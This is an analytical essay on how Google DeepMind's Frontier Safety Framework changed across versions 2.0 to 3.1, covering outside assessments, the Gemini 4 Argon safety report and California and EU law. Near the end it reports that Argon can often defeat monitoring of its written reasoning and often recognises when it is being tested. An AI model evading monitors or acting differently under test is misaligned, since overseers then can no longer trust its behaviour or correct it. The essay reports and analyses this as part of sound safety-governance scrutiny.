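Google now considers competitors' models at a later stage, when it judges whether a particular model is safe enough to release. The safety case for a model at a misuse CCL "could take into account" whether another company's public model has reached the same CCL with less effective safeguards, in which case Google's release is "less likely to materially increase risk". Under the acceptance criteria, security may match that of comparable models, and Google may lower a recommended level if its model is no more capable than public models with weaker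 security. Version 2.0 had allowed a similar adjustment only where the other models "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Google dropped that condition, so a rival's poorly secured model can now count in favour of Google's release even if it has already caused harm.

There is a good argument for looking at added risk. If a model that helps with cyberattacks is already available to everyone with no safeguards, holding back a better-protected model of the same ability would deprive legitimate users of it and hinder very few attackers. But a safer model can still add substantial risk. If the rival's safeguards stop 50% of attackers and Google's stop 80%, an attacker who can try both models fails only if both stop them. If the two sets of safeguards work independently, that happens 40% of the time (0.5 × 0.8), so 60% of attackers succeed instead of 50%. Releasing Google's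 model therefore increases the number of successful attackers by a fifth, even though it is much safer than the rival's.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that when companies measure risk against each other, one company that lowers its standards lowers the baseline for all the rest. It also reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raised the opposite concern, that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

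Google's new wording is narrower than the old clause. Read literally, version 2.0 let Google skip the review before release because of what a rival did. Under version 3.0, Google must hold the review, and the rival's product is one consideration in it. For ML R&D, Google doesn't list rivals' deployment safeguards as a consideration, although its security can still match theirs. But Google might never have used the old clause, because it would be embarrassing for a company to abandon its whole framework by pointing at a competitor. The new clause is a routine part of every safety case for a misuse CCL, and Google could rely on it at each release without anyone outside noticing.

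Stelling and colleagues count this as a weakening, but they overstate it. They quote a phrase about using "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" to justify deployment decisions, but that phrase is not in version 3.0. They also say that version 2.0 had no such provision. That is fair for decisions about releasing individual models, but it leaves out the much broader clause that Google had just removed.

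### Wider triggers, vaguer judges

Changing "general availability" to "external deployments" closes the gap that the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro exposed. A model that hundreds of millions of people can use is externally deployed, whatever Google calls it. A release to a few selected testers appears to count too, since Google lists "small scale and private deployments" among the things a safety case can consider. Google can review a small trial less strictly than a public launch, but it still has to review it.

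However, the rule depends on Google finding that a model has reached a CCL, and Google rewrote the CCLs at the same time. Version 2.0 had two cyber CCLs with numerical benchmarks. Version 3.0 has one, which a model reaches when it gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. For AI research, version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Flynn and colleagues wrote that Google had "sharpened" the definitions to pick out the critical threats. Stelling and colleagues counted the same changes against the framework as a loss of precision. Both descriptions are defensible, because the new definitions are closer to the severe harm people fear, but an outsider could test a model far more easily against a cost reduction or a doubling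 than against "sufficient uplift".

Google also stopped naming the bodies that make its decisions. Version 2.0 gave three councils as examples, but version 3.0 refers to "the appropriate governance function". The names were never binding, so removing them gives Google little extra freedom, but a journalist now has no council to ask about. More seriously, version 3.0 drops the promise that a governance body would approve each response plan. Google still "will assess" how close a model is to the CCL when the model reaches an alert threshold, and that assessment still informs a response plan.

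Version 3.0 says the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" after release, whereas version 2.0 said it would be updated. Stelling and colleagues note that Google also cut its list of what this monitoring should draw on, such as misuse incidents and continued testing of the safeguards.

For deceptive models, version 3.0 keeps the two warning levels and describes the whole section as "illustrative only". At the lower level, monitoring the model's reasoning is "one possible mitigation". Version 3.0 drops the advice that developers should write safety cases, and it sets no acceptance criteria or security level. Nothing in this section would stop Google from releasing a model that reached the higher level, where monitoring no longer works reliably. Some of the protection has moved to the ML R&D section, where the safety case has to consider misalignment and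 the "only after" rule applies. This strengthens the safeguards for models able to accelerate AI research, but it would not cover a model that was good at evading oversight and mediocre at research.

The clearest promise in version 3.0 is that the framework "will be updated at least once a year". The wording is firm and specific, and anyone can check whether Google has kept the promise, which it did by publishing version 3.1 after seven months. The promise is also easy to keep, because Google "may" change its CCLs and methods as part of the update but doesn't have to. The update process includes an assessment of whether Google has followed the framework. A governance body will review that assessment, but Google doesn't promise to publish it.

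### How outside assessors marked the framework

Three organisations assessed Google in December 2025, when version 3.0 was in force. Their results look contradictory because the organisations measured different things.

| Assessment | What it judges | Result for Google |
|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | The wording of twelve frameworks, against 65 weighted criteria | 20%, fifth of twelve |
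| METR | The content of twelve frameworks, described without marks | All nine common elements present |
| Future of Life Institute | The conduct and documents of eight companies, on 35 indicators | C overall, C+ for safety frameworks |

Stelling and colleagues did their work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each of a set of criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They read only the frameworks, so companies got no credit for good practices they hadn't written down, and "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing wording on every criterion would have scored 54%.

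Google scored 27% for treating risks, 22% for identifying them, 21% for analysing them and 12% for governance, where only Magic and Cohere scored lower. Meta scored one point higher than Google overall, partly because Google relied more on discretionary phrases. AI Lab Watch, which scores companies on more than their frameworks, had given Google 20% and Meta 5%.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for evaluation frequency because it specifies tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. That is very close to the schedule Google aimed for in 2024 and then deleted. Four companies scored 50% on halting development when safeguards fall short, and the other eight, including Google, scored 25% or less.

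The scoring has flaws that matter for Google. Google earned 75% on one criterion for referring to RAND security levels, although it only recommends those levels and can accept less. xAI got 50% on halting for saying it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, which is no firmer than the hold Google had just deleted. Stelling and colleagues accept that scoring involves judgement and that they check whether a process is described, not whether it is any good. Their list of changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 has five items, all of which weaken the framework. It leaves out the wider release rule, the firmer testing trigger and the deletion of the hold.

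They make a stronger case when they complain that companies change their frameworks without explaining why. Outsiders then can't tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. They contrast this with Anthropic, which removed its own commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026 but published long explanations, so readers could judge its reasons for themselves.

In METR's survey, Google is one of six companies whose policies contain all nine common elements. Stelling and colleagues gave those six policies scores ranging from 18% to 34%, so policies that share these elements can still differ considerably.

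The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, gathered model cards, test results and companies' survey answers up to 8 November 2025. Eight experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Google came third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. For safety frameworks alone, all three received a C+, although Stelling and colleagues had found a wide gap between Google's framework and those of the other two. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the wording of version 3.0 affected Google's grade.

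Google's overall grade had been a C− in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), when version 2.0 was in force. The rise to a C is weak evidence that version 3.0 was better, because the institute had changed its indicators and gave Google credit for completing the survey and sharing details of its whistleblowing policy. The institute asked Google for measurable thresholds, clearer relationships among its internal governance bodies, and "mechanisms for acting on thresholds being passed", which is roughly what a pause clause provides.

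Google received another C in July 2026, after version 3.1 had replaced version 3.0. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Google with adding manipulation and misalignment to its framework, though version 2.0 had already covered deceptive models. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index also found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments.

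### The test case under version 3.0

The eightfold rise in effective compute does not directly trigger testing, because Google now tests by release and by capability. If the model is new and unreleased, it isn't overdue for testing. Once Google gives it to anyone outside the company, a risk assessment is due, and Google would have trouble explaining a launch without one. If the model updates one already in service, Google has to decide whether the capability gain is material. After such a large rise in compute, Google could hardly deny that it is, unless the model's benchmark scores barely changed.

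At the alert threshold, Google has to assess how close the model is to the cyber CCL and draw up a response plan. Google is no longer committed to showing that plan to a governance body.

If the model reaches the CCL before its safeguards are finished, Google can't deploy it externally until the governance function finds the safety case adequate. This rule is stricter than version 2.0's because it now blocks releases to selected testers as well as full launches. Training can continue without the misuse safeguards. If the security work is unfinished, Google can continue training as long as it judges the existing security level adequate. If it judges the level inadequate, the criteria imply that it should stop, but a critic could only cite an implication in a list of examples.

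The rival's product doesn't change whether the model has reached the CCL, because Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. Google must still do the review, but the rival's product could decide the outcome. The rival is already selling a similar model with weaker safeguards, which is almost exactly the example Google gives of a release that is less likely to add much risk. Version 3.0 would allow the governance function to approve the half-finished safeguards on that basis, or to refuse them because they still leave too much risk.

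## April 2026: version 3.1 tightens some conditions and loosens others

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, just under seven months after version 3.0. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* that it was still the newest edition on Google DeepMind's list five months later, and no later version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Although the version number rose only from 3.0 to 3.1, Google changed when it tests a model, when it retests one, and how it decides that a model's risk is acceptable.

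Google also listed its changes for the first time. Three of the six entries are specific: a lower threshold for weapons risks, a merged section on AI research and misalignment, and higher recommended security. The other three are "more detail on our risk management process", a description of internal governance, and a glossary.

| Subject | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Effect | In Google's list? |
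|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a new model | "for" its first external deployment | "prior to" it, except for some low-risk releases | Firmer, with an exception | Only as "more detail" |
| Retesting a later version | after a material gain | after a material gain that Google believes could undermine its earlier justification | Weaker | Only as "more detail" |
| Early alert, CCL still distant | the plan may add tests | the plan may move the alert threshold | Weaker | Only as "more detail" |
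| Choice of safeguards | no statement on timing | "may be determined when" a threshold is reached | Weaker | Only as "more detail" |
| Accepting a model at a CCL | "if, for example" conditions hold | "if" conditions hold | Firmer | Only as "more detail" |
| Security at misuse CCLs | level 2 recommended | Level 2+ recommended | Higher, still a recommendation | Yes |
| Models that can evade basic oversight | "illustrative only" | "will carry out periodic" assessments; safeguards "will be applied" | Firmer | Yes |
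| Models that can evade monitoring too | a second, higher level | no such level | Removed | No |
| Revising the framework | "will be updated" yearly | "will be reviewed" yearly | Weaker | No |
| Google's confidence in its process | "reliably prevent" | "prevent" | Style | No |

Rijo describes the last three entries in Google's list as editorial. That description fits the governance section, but the "more detail" entry covers five rows of the table, and each of those edits changes what Google has to do. The list also omits that Google dropped its promise of a yearly update.

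The announcement was even shorter, at two sentences, which Google added to the September 2025 post by Flynn and colleagues. Google issued no press release, as the GovAI post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out. The added sentences mention the new lower thresholds and the fuller description of the process, but nothing that became looser.

### Tests before the first release

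Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind assessed a new frontier model "for" its first external deployment, which didn't clearly require the assessment to come first. Version 3.1 changes "for" to "prior to". If this wording had applied in March 2025, Google would have had to finish its framework tests before giving Gemini 2.5 Pro to all its free users. The "experimental" label would not have exempted that release, because the new glossary treats any release "to entities outside of Google" as external. Google also deleted the exception that let it skip steps when an earlier assessment was "still appropriate", so it can no longer use that exception to rely on an older model's tests for a new one.

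The glossary also defines a new frontier model. Google treats two versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same "foundational training run". A frontier model has general capabilities that "near or exceed those of other Google models". This definition excludes a model that lags well behind Google's best overall, even if it is unusually good at one dangerous task. Google "may" check whether such models need a full assessment.

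A footnote makes an exception for "low-risk external deployments", which the glossary defines as small, private releases to particular groups or organisations. Google may skip the assessment for such a release if its governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable "even if the model has reached" a threshold. The most natural reading is that Google must assume the model has reached a CCL, and needs both a safety case and a finding that the release is acceptable on that assumption. A looser reading would excuse Google from the safety case too, since nobody can say that an untested model has reached a CCL.

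The exception is reasonable on the stricter reading, because Google may need outside testers to help it work out what a model can do. Its weak point is the definition of "low-risk", which depends on how many people get the model and whether the release is private, but not on what those people could do with it.

### When a later version needs new tests

Under version 3.0, Google would reassess a later version of a model if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better, because such gains could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the model's risk. Version 3.1 turns that explanation into an additional condition. Google can now find a large gain and still not reassess the model if it doesn't believe the gain "could materially undermine" those reasons.

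Suppose an update makes a model 30% better at writing software, and the last assessment found the model far below the cyber CCL. Version 3.0 called for another assessment. Under version 3.1, Google can reason that the model is still well short of the CCL and save its testers' time for more important releases. However, an outsider who thought Google should have retested would have to show what Google believed. Google "may" check by running light versions of its early warning evaluations, but it can also rely on general benchmarks, and a model could get much better at hacking while its general scores barely change.

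Other edits in the same passage make it stricter. Google now measures the gain against the last version it fully assessed, so a series of small updates can add up to a material gain. It makes this comparison after a post-training run (the later stage of training, which shapes how the finished model behaves). Version 3.0 gave such a run only as an example of when Google might make the comparison. Google also removed a limit that ended the duty to retest once it had deployed a more capable model.

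But the new sentence applies only to versions that Google deploys externally. Google does not promise to repeat the full assessment for an improved version that it uses only in-house.

### Later warnings and later choices

When a model set off an alert but was still far from the CCL, version 3.0 let Google respond with extra tests. The example in version 3.1 is "updating the alert threshold", which Google mentions only for cases where it judges the risks acceptable. An alert that goes off too early does need adjusting. But Google would learn more about the model from extra tests, while a higher threshold lets the next model become more capable before anyone is warned.

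The glossary also makes the safety buffer look thin, because it says Google sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than CCLs. In the earlier example, where the CCL is 600 units of effective compute, a marginally earlier threshold might be 550. If each new model has twice the effective compute of the last, Google could test one at 350, get no alert, and then test the next at 700, well past the CCL. To be sure of a warning, it would need a threshold of 300. The same entry says the thresholds are meant to allow for a model that reaches a CCL between assessments, so "marginally" may just be a careless word, but it is the only indication in version 3.1 of how wide the buffer is.

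Google also writes that its specific safeguards "may be determined when" a model reaches a threshold, because it can't always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will need. Its researchers made the same argument in 2024 for not committing to details, and it remains fair. Google still starts a response plan at the alert threshold, so it should have a general plan by the time it chooses specific safeguards.

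The delay matters little for misuse safeguards, which must be in place before release anyway, but it matters more for security. A thief can steal the weights on the day the model reaches the CCL, and security work such as vetting staff or isolating systems can take months. If Google chose those measures only then, it could still say it had followed the framework, even though the alert threshold exists to give it time to prepare.

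### Firmer conditions and higher security

Google deleted "for example" from its conditions for accepting a model at a CCL, so it can no longer say that they are only examples. The conditions still follow "if" rather than "only if", but most people would now read them as requirements, just as they would take "you may enter if you have a ticket" to mean that people without tickets may not enter.

The conditions are as flexible as before. Google can still "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate, and it has added an example of how, "based on mitigations already in place". It could therefore decide that its existing security is enough.

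This also limits the effect of the new Security Level 2+, which Google recommends for models at the weapons, cyber and manipulation CCLs. It starts from RAND level 2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google's examples include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks on staff with sensitive access, and round-the-clock searches for intruders. These are much more concrete than anything Google had written about level 2, but it writes only that the new level "may include" them.

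*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says in its subtitle that Google "commits to a higher security standard", which is too strong, because Google still presents the levels as the minimum that the whole field "should apply". For cyber, Google now justifies Level 2+ in the same words it had used for Level 2. In the list of changes, Google says it raised the level to protect against "non-state actors and insider threats", but it doesn't explain why Level 2 had been enough in September.

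### New thresholds below the critical ones

The Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) extend the release rule to more models. A model that reaches the weapons TCL now needs a review before external deployment, as a model at a Critical Capability Level (CCL) does, but it doesn't need a safety case. Under version 3.0, Google would have deemed the same model acceptable with no further conditions.

The weapons TCL and CCL describe the same attackers and the same kind of help, but the TCL covers "significant" harm and the CCL "severe" harm. The GovAI post rightly objects that Google never explains the difference, which matters because a model at the CCL needs a safety case and has a recommended security level. Google recommends no security level for the TCL, although one of the TCL's acceptance conditions refers to "the recommended security level stated below". For a model at the weapons TCL, Google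 would have to use one of the alternatives to that condition.

The second TCL concerns misalignment. A model reaches it when it is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. The wording is almost identical to that of the lower of the two deception levels in version 3.0, where Google called the whole section illustrative and attached no conditions to it. Google now says it "will carry out periodic" risk assessments of such a model. If Google judges the risk from internal use unacceptable without further safeguards, those safeguards "will be applied". It also reviews the model before external deployment and high-risk internal use.

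This is the biggest improvement in version 3.1, although each promise leaves Google some leeway. "Periodic" sets no interval, so one assessment a year would be enough. Google would break its promise to apply safeguards only if it found a risk unacceptable and then did nothing about it, and few companies would put that on record. Google can also accept the model without relying on safeguards if it thinks the model is "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

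Version 3.1 also weakened the framework in two ways. First, it moved this level from the critical category to the tracked one. Google now treats a model that might significantly undermine human control as a risk of significant but not severe harm, and asks for no safety case. Second, it deleted the higher deception level, which covered models that could undermine control even while Google monitors their outputs. Version 3.0 proposed no safeguard for that level beyond "future work", so Google dropped no commitment by deleting it, but the framework no longer identifies the point at which its main safeguard stops working.

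Google also changed the wording from "large scale" internal deployments to "high-risk" ones. It had never defined "large scale", but the glossary gives examples of high-risk use, such as automating AI research or building Google's own security systems. The new wording covers a small team doing dangerous work, but probably not a whole company using a model to write emails. This fits the danger better, though Google decides which uses are high-risk.

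### A yearly review that nobody can see

Google replaced its promise to update the framework at least once a year with a promise to review it. If April 2027 passes with no new text, outsiders won't know whether Google reviewed the framework and found nothing to change or didn't review it at all. The old promise guaranteed a dated document that people could compare with the last one, even if the rules hadn't improved.

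Deleting "reliably" from "reliably prevent" does not change Google's commitments, because the sentence only describes what Google believes its process can do. A critic could have quoted the old word after a failure, and Google may have decided that it was claiming too much. Other edits are clearly stylistic, such as the switch from "organisations" to "organizations".

### The GovAI reading, and who "Google" is

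The GovAI post, by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls version 3.1 a "meaningful improvement", mainly because of the tracked levels and the security standard. It finds the new governance section short on detail. Google writes that it has escalation procedures and has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", but doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. The post also finds external accountability limited, since Google says it will involve outside experts "as needed" without specifying when or what they would see. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

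These criticisms are right, and the governance section is weaker than the post suggests, because version 2.0 had named three councils and required approval of response plans. The post's overall verdict is harder to accept in full, because it discusses the changes Google listed and welcomes the clearer account of retesting, but doesn't mention the extra condition on retesting, the footnote on low-risk releases or the end of the yearly update. Version 3.1 is probably still an improvement on balance, since it requires tests before release and includes the first real procedure for misalignment, but the improvement is smaller than Google's list would suggest.

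According to a footnote to the post, the document now refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". But the body of version 3.0 already referred only to "Google". Both versions use "we" in their promises, and Google doesn't define the term in either.

The wider name still has some effect. The glossary in version 3.1 treats everyone employed by Google as internal and everyone else as external, so a product team that puts Gemini into Search can't easily say that the framework binds only the laboratory. But giving a model to tens of thousands of Google employees outside the laboratory counts as internal deployment and doesn't trigger the test before release.

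According to a Russian summary of a Quartz report, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), Google decided to move the 90 people who assess its models' risks, including weapons risks, out of Google DeepMind in September and into Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Several of them worried about their independence and their access to the developers. Helen King, who leads the team, said that its work and access would not change. The move would have required rewriting a framework that named only Google DeepMind, but version 3.1 needed no change because it doesn't specify which part of Google does the testing or how independent the testers must be.

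### Gemini 4 Argon and the wording in practice

Google's reports on individual models show how it applies these clauses. Its safety page directs readers to them for full test results, although the framework doesn't promise to publish any. The fullest so far is the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). Mowshowitz gives its length as 217 pages in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a post on his Substack, thezvi. The May 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had 17 pages.

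Argon is clearly a new frontier model, and *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), the announcement of 30 September, calls it "our frontier model". Google therefore had to assess it before the first external deployment or use the footnote. That deployment went to trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind programme (*What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model to hunt security bugs?*, The Indian Express, 2026). Google's safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), appeared 13 days later. The dates alone don't show when Google finished its tests, because the framework lets it test first and publish later.

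If Google did use the footnote, Argon is an awkward example of a "low-risk" release. *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* (Hindustan Times, 2026) quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying that trusted defenders and Google's own teams would get the model "without cyber guardrails". This makes sense because defenders have to find the same flaws that attackers look for. The release could count as low-risk under the glossary's definition, because it was private and went to particular organisations. But with the usual safeguards switched off, any safety case would have had to depend on who the recipients were and how well they guarded their access.

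The Indian Express reports that Google engineers were also using Argon to debug code, move large codebases and design algorithms, and that a team of Argon agents found memory savings across Google's data centres. None of this would trigger the pre-release test. Some of it might be high-risk internal use, which requires a review if the model has reached a misalignment or AI research threshold, but Google would need to have tested the model to know whether it had.

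Google says in the report's executive summary, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the cyber CCL, the weapons CCL for biological information, and the stealth TCL. Version 3.1 sets conditions only for a model that has "reached" a threshold, so read literally, a model that is only approaching one is acceptable as it is. Google did not rely on this, and says it added safeguards in response to the new capabilities.

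The phrase is especially hard to apply to the stealth threshold, because that threshold is itself defined by what Google "cannot rule out". Google couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching the point at which it couldn't rule out a loss of control, and a reader can't tell from this whether the promise of periodic assessments has taken effect.

Google did more than that promise requires. It added broad assessments of how far AI had automated its own research, the risk of losing control, and the model's propensities. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though some parts of the work were becoming automated. The report also has sections on independent external testing for all three kinds of misuse.

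Mowshowitz's summary of the Argon report shows why the deleted deception level might have been useful. He writes that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then does worse on hard tasks. The old level concerned models that could undermine control despite monitoring. If it had been kept, Google would have had to say whether Argon reached it, though the summary doesn't prove that Argon would have. Mowshowitz adds that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did, which makes it harder to use good behaviour in tests as evidence of safe propensities. Such propensities are one of the grounds on which version 3.1 lets Google accept such a model.

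Mowshowitz thinks broad assessments work well at a company with a strong safety culture and fail completely at one that only wants to look safe. He found the leading companies' decisions reasonable so far, but wrote that "no one is willing to commit to anything". That is slightly too harsh on Google, which has committed to testing before release. But it does apply to the three new assessments, which Google has not promised to publish and could leave out of its next report.

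### The test case under version 3.1

An eightfold rise in effective compute still doesn't make a model overdue for testing. A rise that large probably means a new foundational training run, the result of which counts as a new model, and Google has to assess a new model before any external deployment except a low-risk one. If the rise came from further training of an existing model, Google would have to retest the model only if it believed the gain could undermine its earlier reasoning.

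When the model reaches the alert threshold, Google has to assess how close it is to the cyber CCL and analyse the risk. The result informs a response plan, which no governance body has to approve. Moving the threshold would not be a sensible response, because this model is about to reach the CCL.

If the model reaches the capability level before its safeguards are finished, Google can't deploy it externally until the governance function reviews a safety case and finds the remaining risk acceptable. A small trial would still need that decision, because the footnote waives only the test. Google can use the model internally before finishing the misuse safeguards, since version 3.1 now explicitly exempts "internal deployment" from them. Training can continue if security reaches Level 2+ or Google judges it adequate. If Google judges it inadequate, a critic has a stronger argument than before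 that training must stop, because the conditions are no longer presented as examples. But Google still hasn't written that it would stop, and it could point out that it was entitled to wait until this point to choose its specific measures.

The rival's product has the same effect as under version 3.0. It doesn't change whether the model has reached the CCL or whether Google must hold the review, but the rival's weaker safeguards count in favour of release. The text would allow the governance function to either approve or reject the unfinished safeguards.

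## 2026: what California and EU law add to the framework's words

Version 3.1 is the first version that Google published after it became unlawful for Google to break its own framework. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The White House accord that Google signed in September 2026 is voluntary.

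Legislators built on frameworks that companies already had. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), finds that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most pro-regulatory state bills had failed to gain traction, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". Google had therefore written much of its framework before California required it to follow one.

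### What SB 53 requires

The main duties fall on companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* includes Google DeepMind among the five to eight companies it thinks the law covers. Each of these companies must:

- write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk;
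- review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate";
- publish any material modification within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a transparency report no later than the deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework.

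The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The law excuses misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but it doesn't excuse a company's failure to follow its framework.

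SB 53 would have affected the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made public 22 days before it published a model card. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google had called the release an experiment and said it used such releases to collect feedback, so it could have claimed this exception, but the claim would have been hard to defend for a model open to hundreds of millions of people. If the claim failed, the card would have been 22 days late. The card also lacked the results that the law now requires companies to summarise.

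SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers less than Google's framework does. It is limited to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that evades control, or a model that carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Google's cyber CCL is mainly about helping human attackers, and its manipulation CCL doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. Google could argue that its promises about those CCLs are outside the law. The Attorney General could reply that SB 53 requires Google to comply with the framework as a whole, and requires courts to interpret the law liberally.

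### Which document Google relies on

A company can meet SB 53 with its existing safety framework or write a separate document. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. According to the GovAI post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, OpenAI has a separate document too, but Google doesn't appear to have one.

Google therefore most likely relies on the Frontier Safety Framework itself, but it doesn't say so there. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind names no law as the basis for the document, and SB 53 appears only in the web address of a footnote link to Anthropic's compliance post. The better evidence is that the text covers the subjects that the law lists. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten of them, including these seven:

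| Subject in SB 53 | Closest wording in version 3.1 |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | The CCLs and TCLs |
| Review before deployment or extensive internal use | "only after" a governance function accepts the remaining risk |
| Use of third parties to assess risk | "we may engage relevant external actors" |
| When a modified model needs new disclosures | a "substantial modification" depends on a material gain that Google believes could undermine its earlier reasoning |
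| Securing weights against insiders and outsiders | recommended security levels |
| Responding to critical safety incidents | Google "strive[s] to learn" from how it handles incidents |
| Internal governance | responsibilities "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" |

Some of these descriptions give very little detail. "We may engage relevant external actors" arguably describes an approach to third-party assessment, even if the approach is to decide each time. A regulator could object that the law requires Google to describe how it uses third parties, and that Google has said only that it might use them.

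The test in the entry on modified models already limits how often Google reassesses a model. If Google also uses it to decide when it owes the public a new transparency report, it will publish those reports less often too. However, Google could not rely on the test alone, because "substantially modified" is a term in the statute, and a court would decide what it means.

### Whether "updated" became "reviewed" because of the law

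Google promised in version 3.0 that the framework "will be updated at least once a year". SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, a week after version 3.0 came out. Under it, a company "shall review and, as appropriate, update" its framework each year. In the next version, Google wrote that the framework "will be reviewed at least once a year" and that the company "may" then make changes. The new sentence uses the statute's verb, "review", and its sequence of a review followed by any needed changes. But Google has not given a reason for the edit, so the connection to SB 53 is an inference.

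Google could also have made the change to limit its legal exposure. SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework, so the old sentence would have made a yearly update a legal duty, even in a year when nothing needed changing, and breaking it could have cost Google money. The statute itself requires only a yearly review. The wording fits both explanations, and both could be true.

European rules are a less likely cause. The EU's code for general-purpose models also has companies assess their frameworks every year and then update them where necessary, but it came out in July 2025, two months before Google wrote "updated" in version 3.0.

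The duty to justify changes may explain why version 3.1 was the first to include a list of them, but the list may not satisfy that duty. SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification" or specify how detailed a justification must be. If the new condition on reassessing models was material, Google had until 17 May 2026 to justify it publicly. In the list, Google gives a reason for the higher security level, but the only entry covering reassessment is "more detail on our risk management process". Google could argue that the condition was a clarification, or that the surrounding text explains it well enough, but it would be harder to defend dropping the yearly update as a clarification.

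### What the EU adds

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* lists Google among the signatories by August 2025 and notes that Meta declined to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign.

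In the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model framework based mainly on this chapter, quotes the Code's definition of state of the art as something that "goes beyond best practice". A signatory's framework has to describe the company's processes for assessing and mitigating risk. METR's template defines tiers of risk, the safeguards for each tier, how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, and when it expects to reach higher tiers. It also covers when lighter tests take place, who is responsible for what, and how the framework changes.

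Version 3.1 includes much of this, some of it in very similar wording. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises the Code as having signatories "clearly define, assign and document" responsibilities "across all organizational levels", which is nearly what Google wrote in its new governance section. The Code also has them specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Google gives almost the same pair as its reason for Security Level 2+. The Code is therefore a plausible source for both additions, though Google doesn't credit it.

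Google published no estimates in version 3.1 of when it expects to reach higher thresholds, but it may still have made them. Signatories deal directly with the European Commission's AI Office, and METR's template has the company publish summaries of its framework "as necessary", so Google may have given the Commission a fuller text than the public one.

The Code's biggest addition is a rule that, in the words of METR's template, development, release or use "proceeds only when corresponding risk is deemed acceptable". In the test case, the Code would require Google to stop training if it judged the risk of further development unacceptable, whereas version 3.1 only implies that it should. Google would still make that judgement itself, and it could find training acceptable but release unacceptable.

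The EU rules also fill gaps in Google's testing schedule. The Commission's guidelines, as METR quotes them, require risk assessment of a model "throughout its entire lifecycle", which begins with the main training run, so a developer can't wait until the first release to assess it. Under the template, a company also repeats the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model hasn't changed since the last report to the AI Office. This sets a fixed interval, though a longer one than the three months Google dropped in version 2.0.

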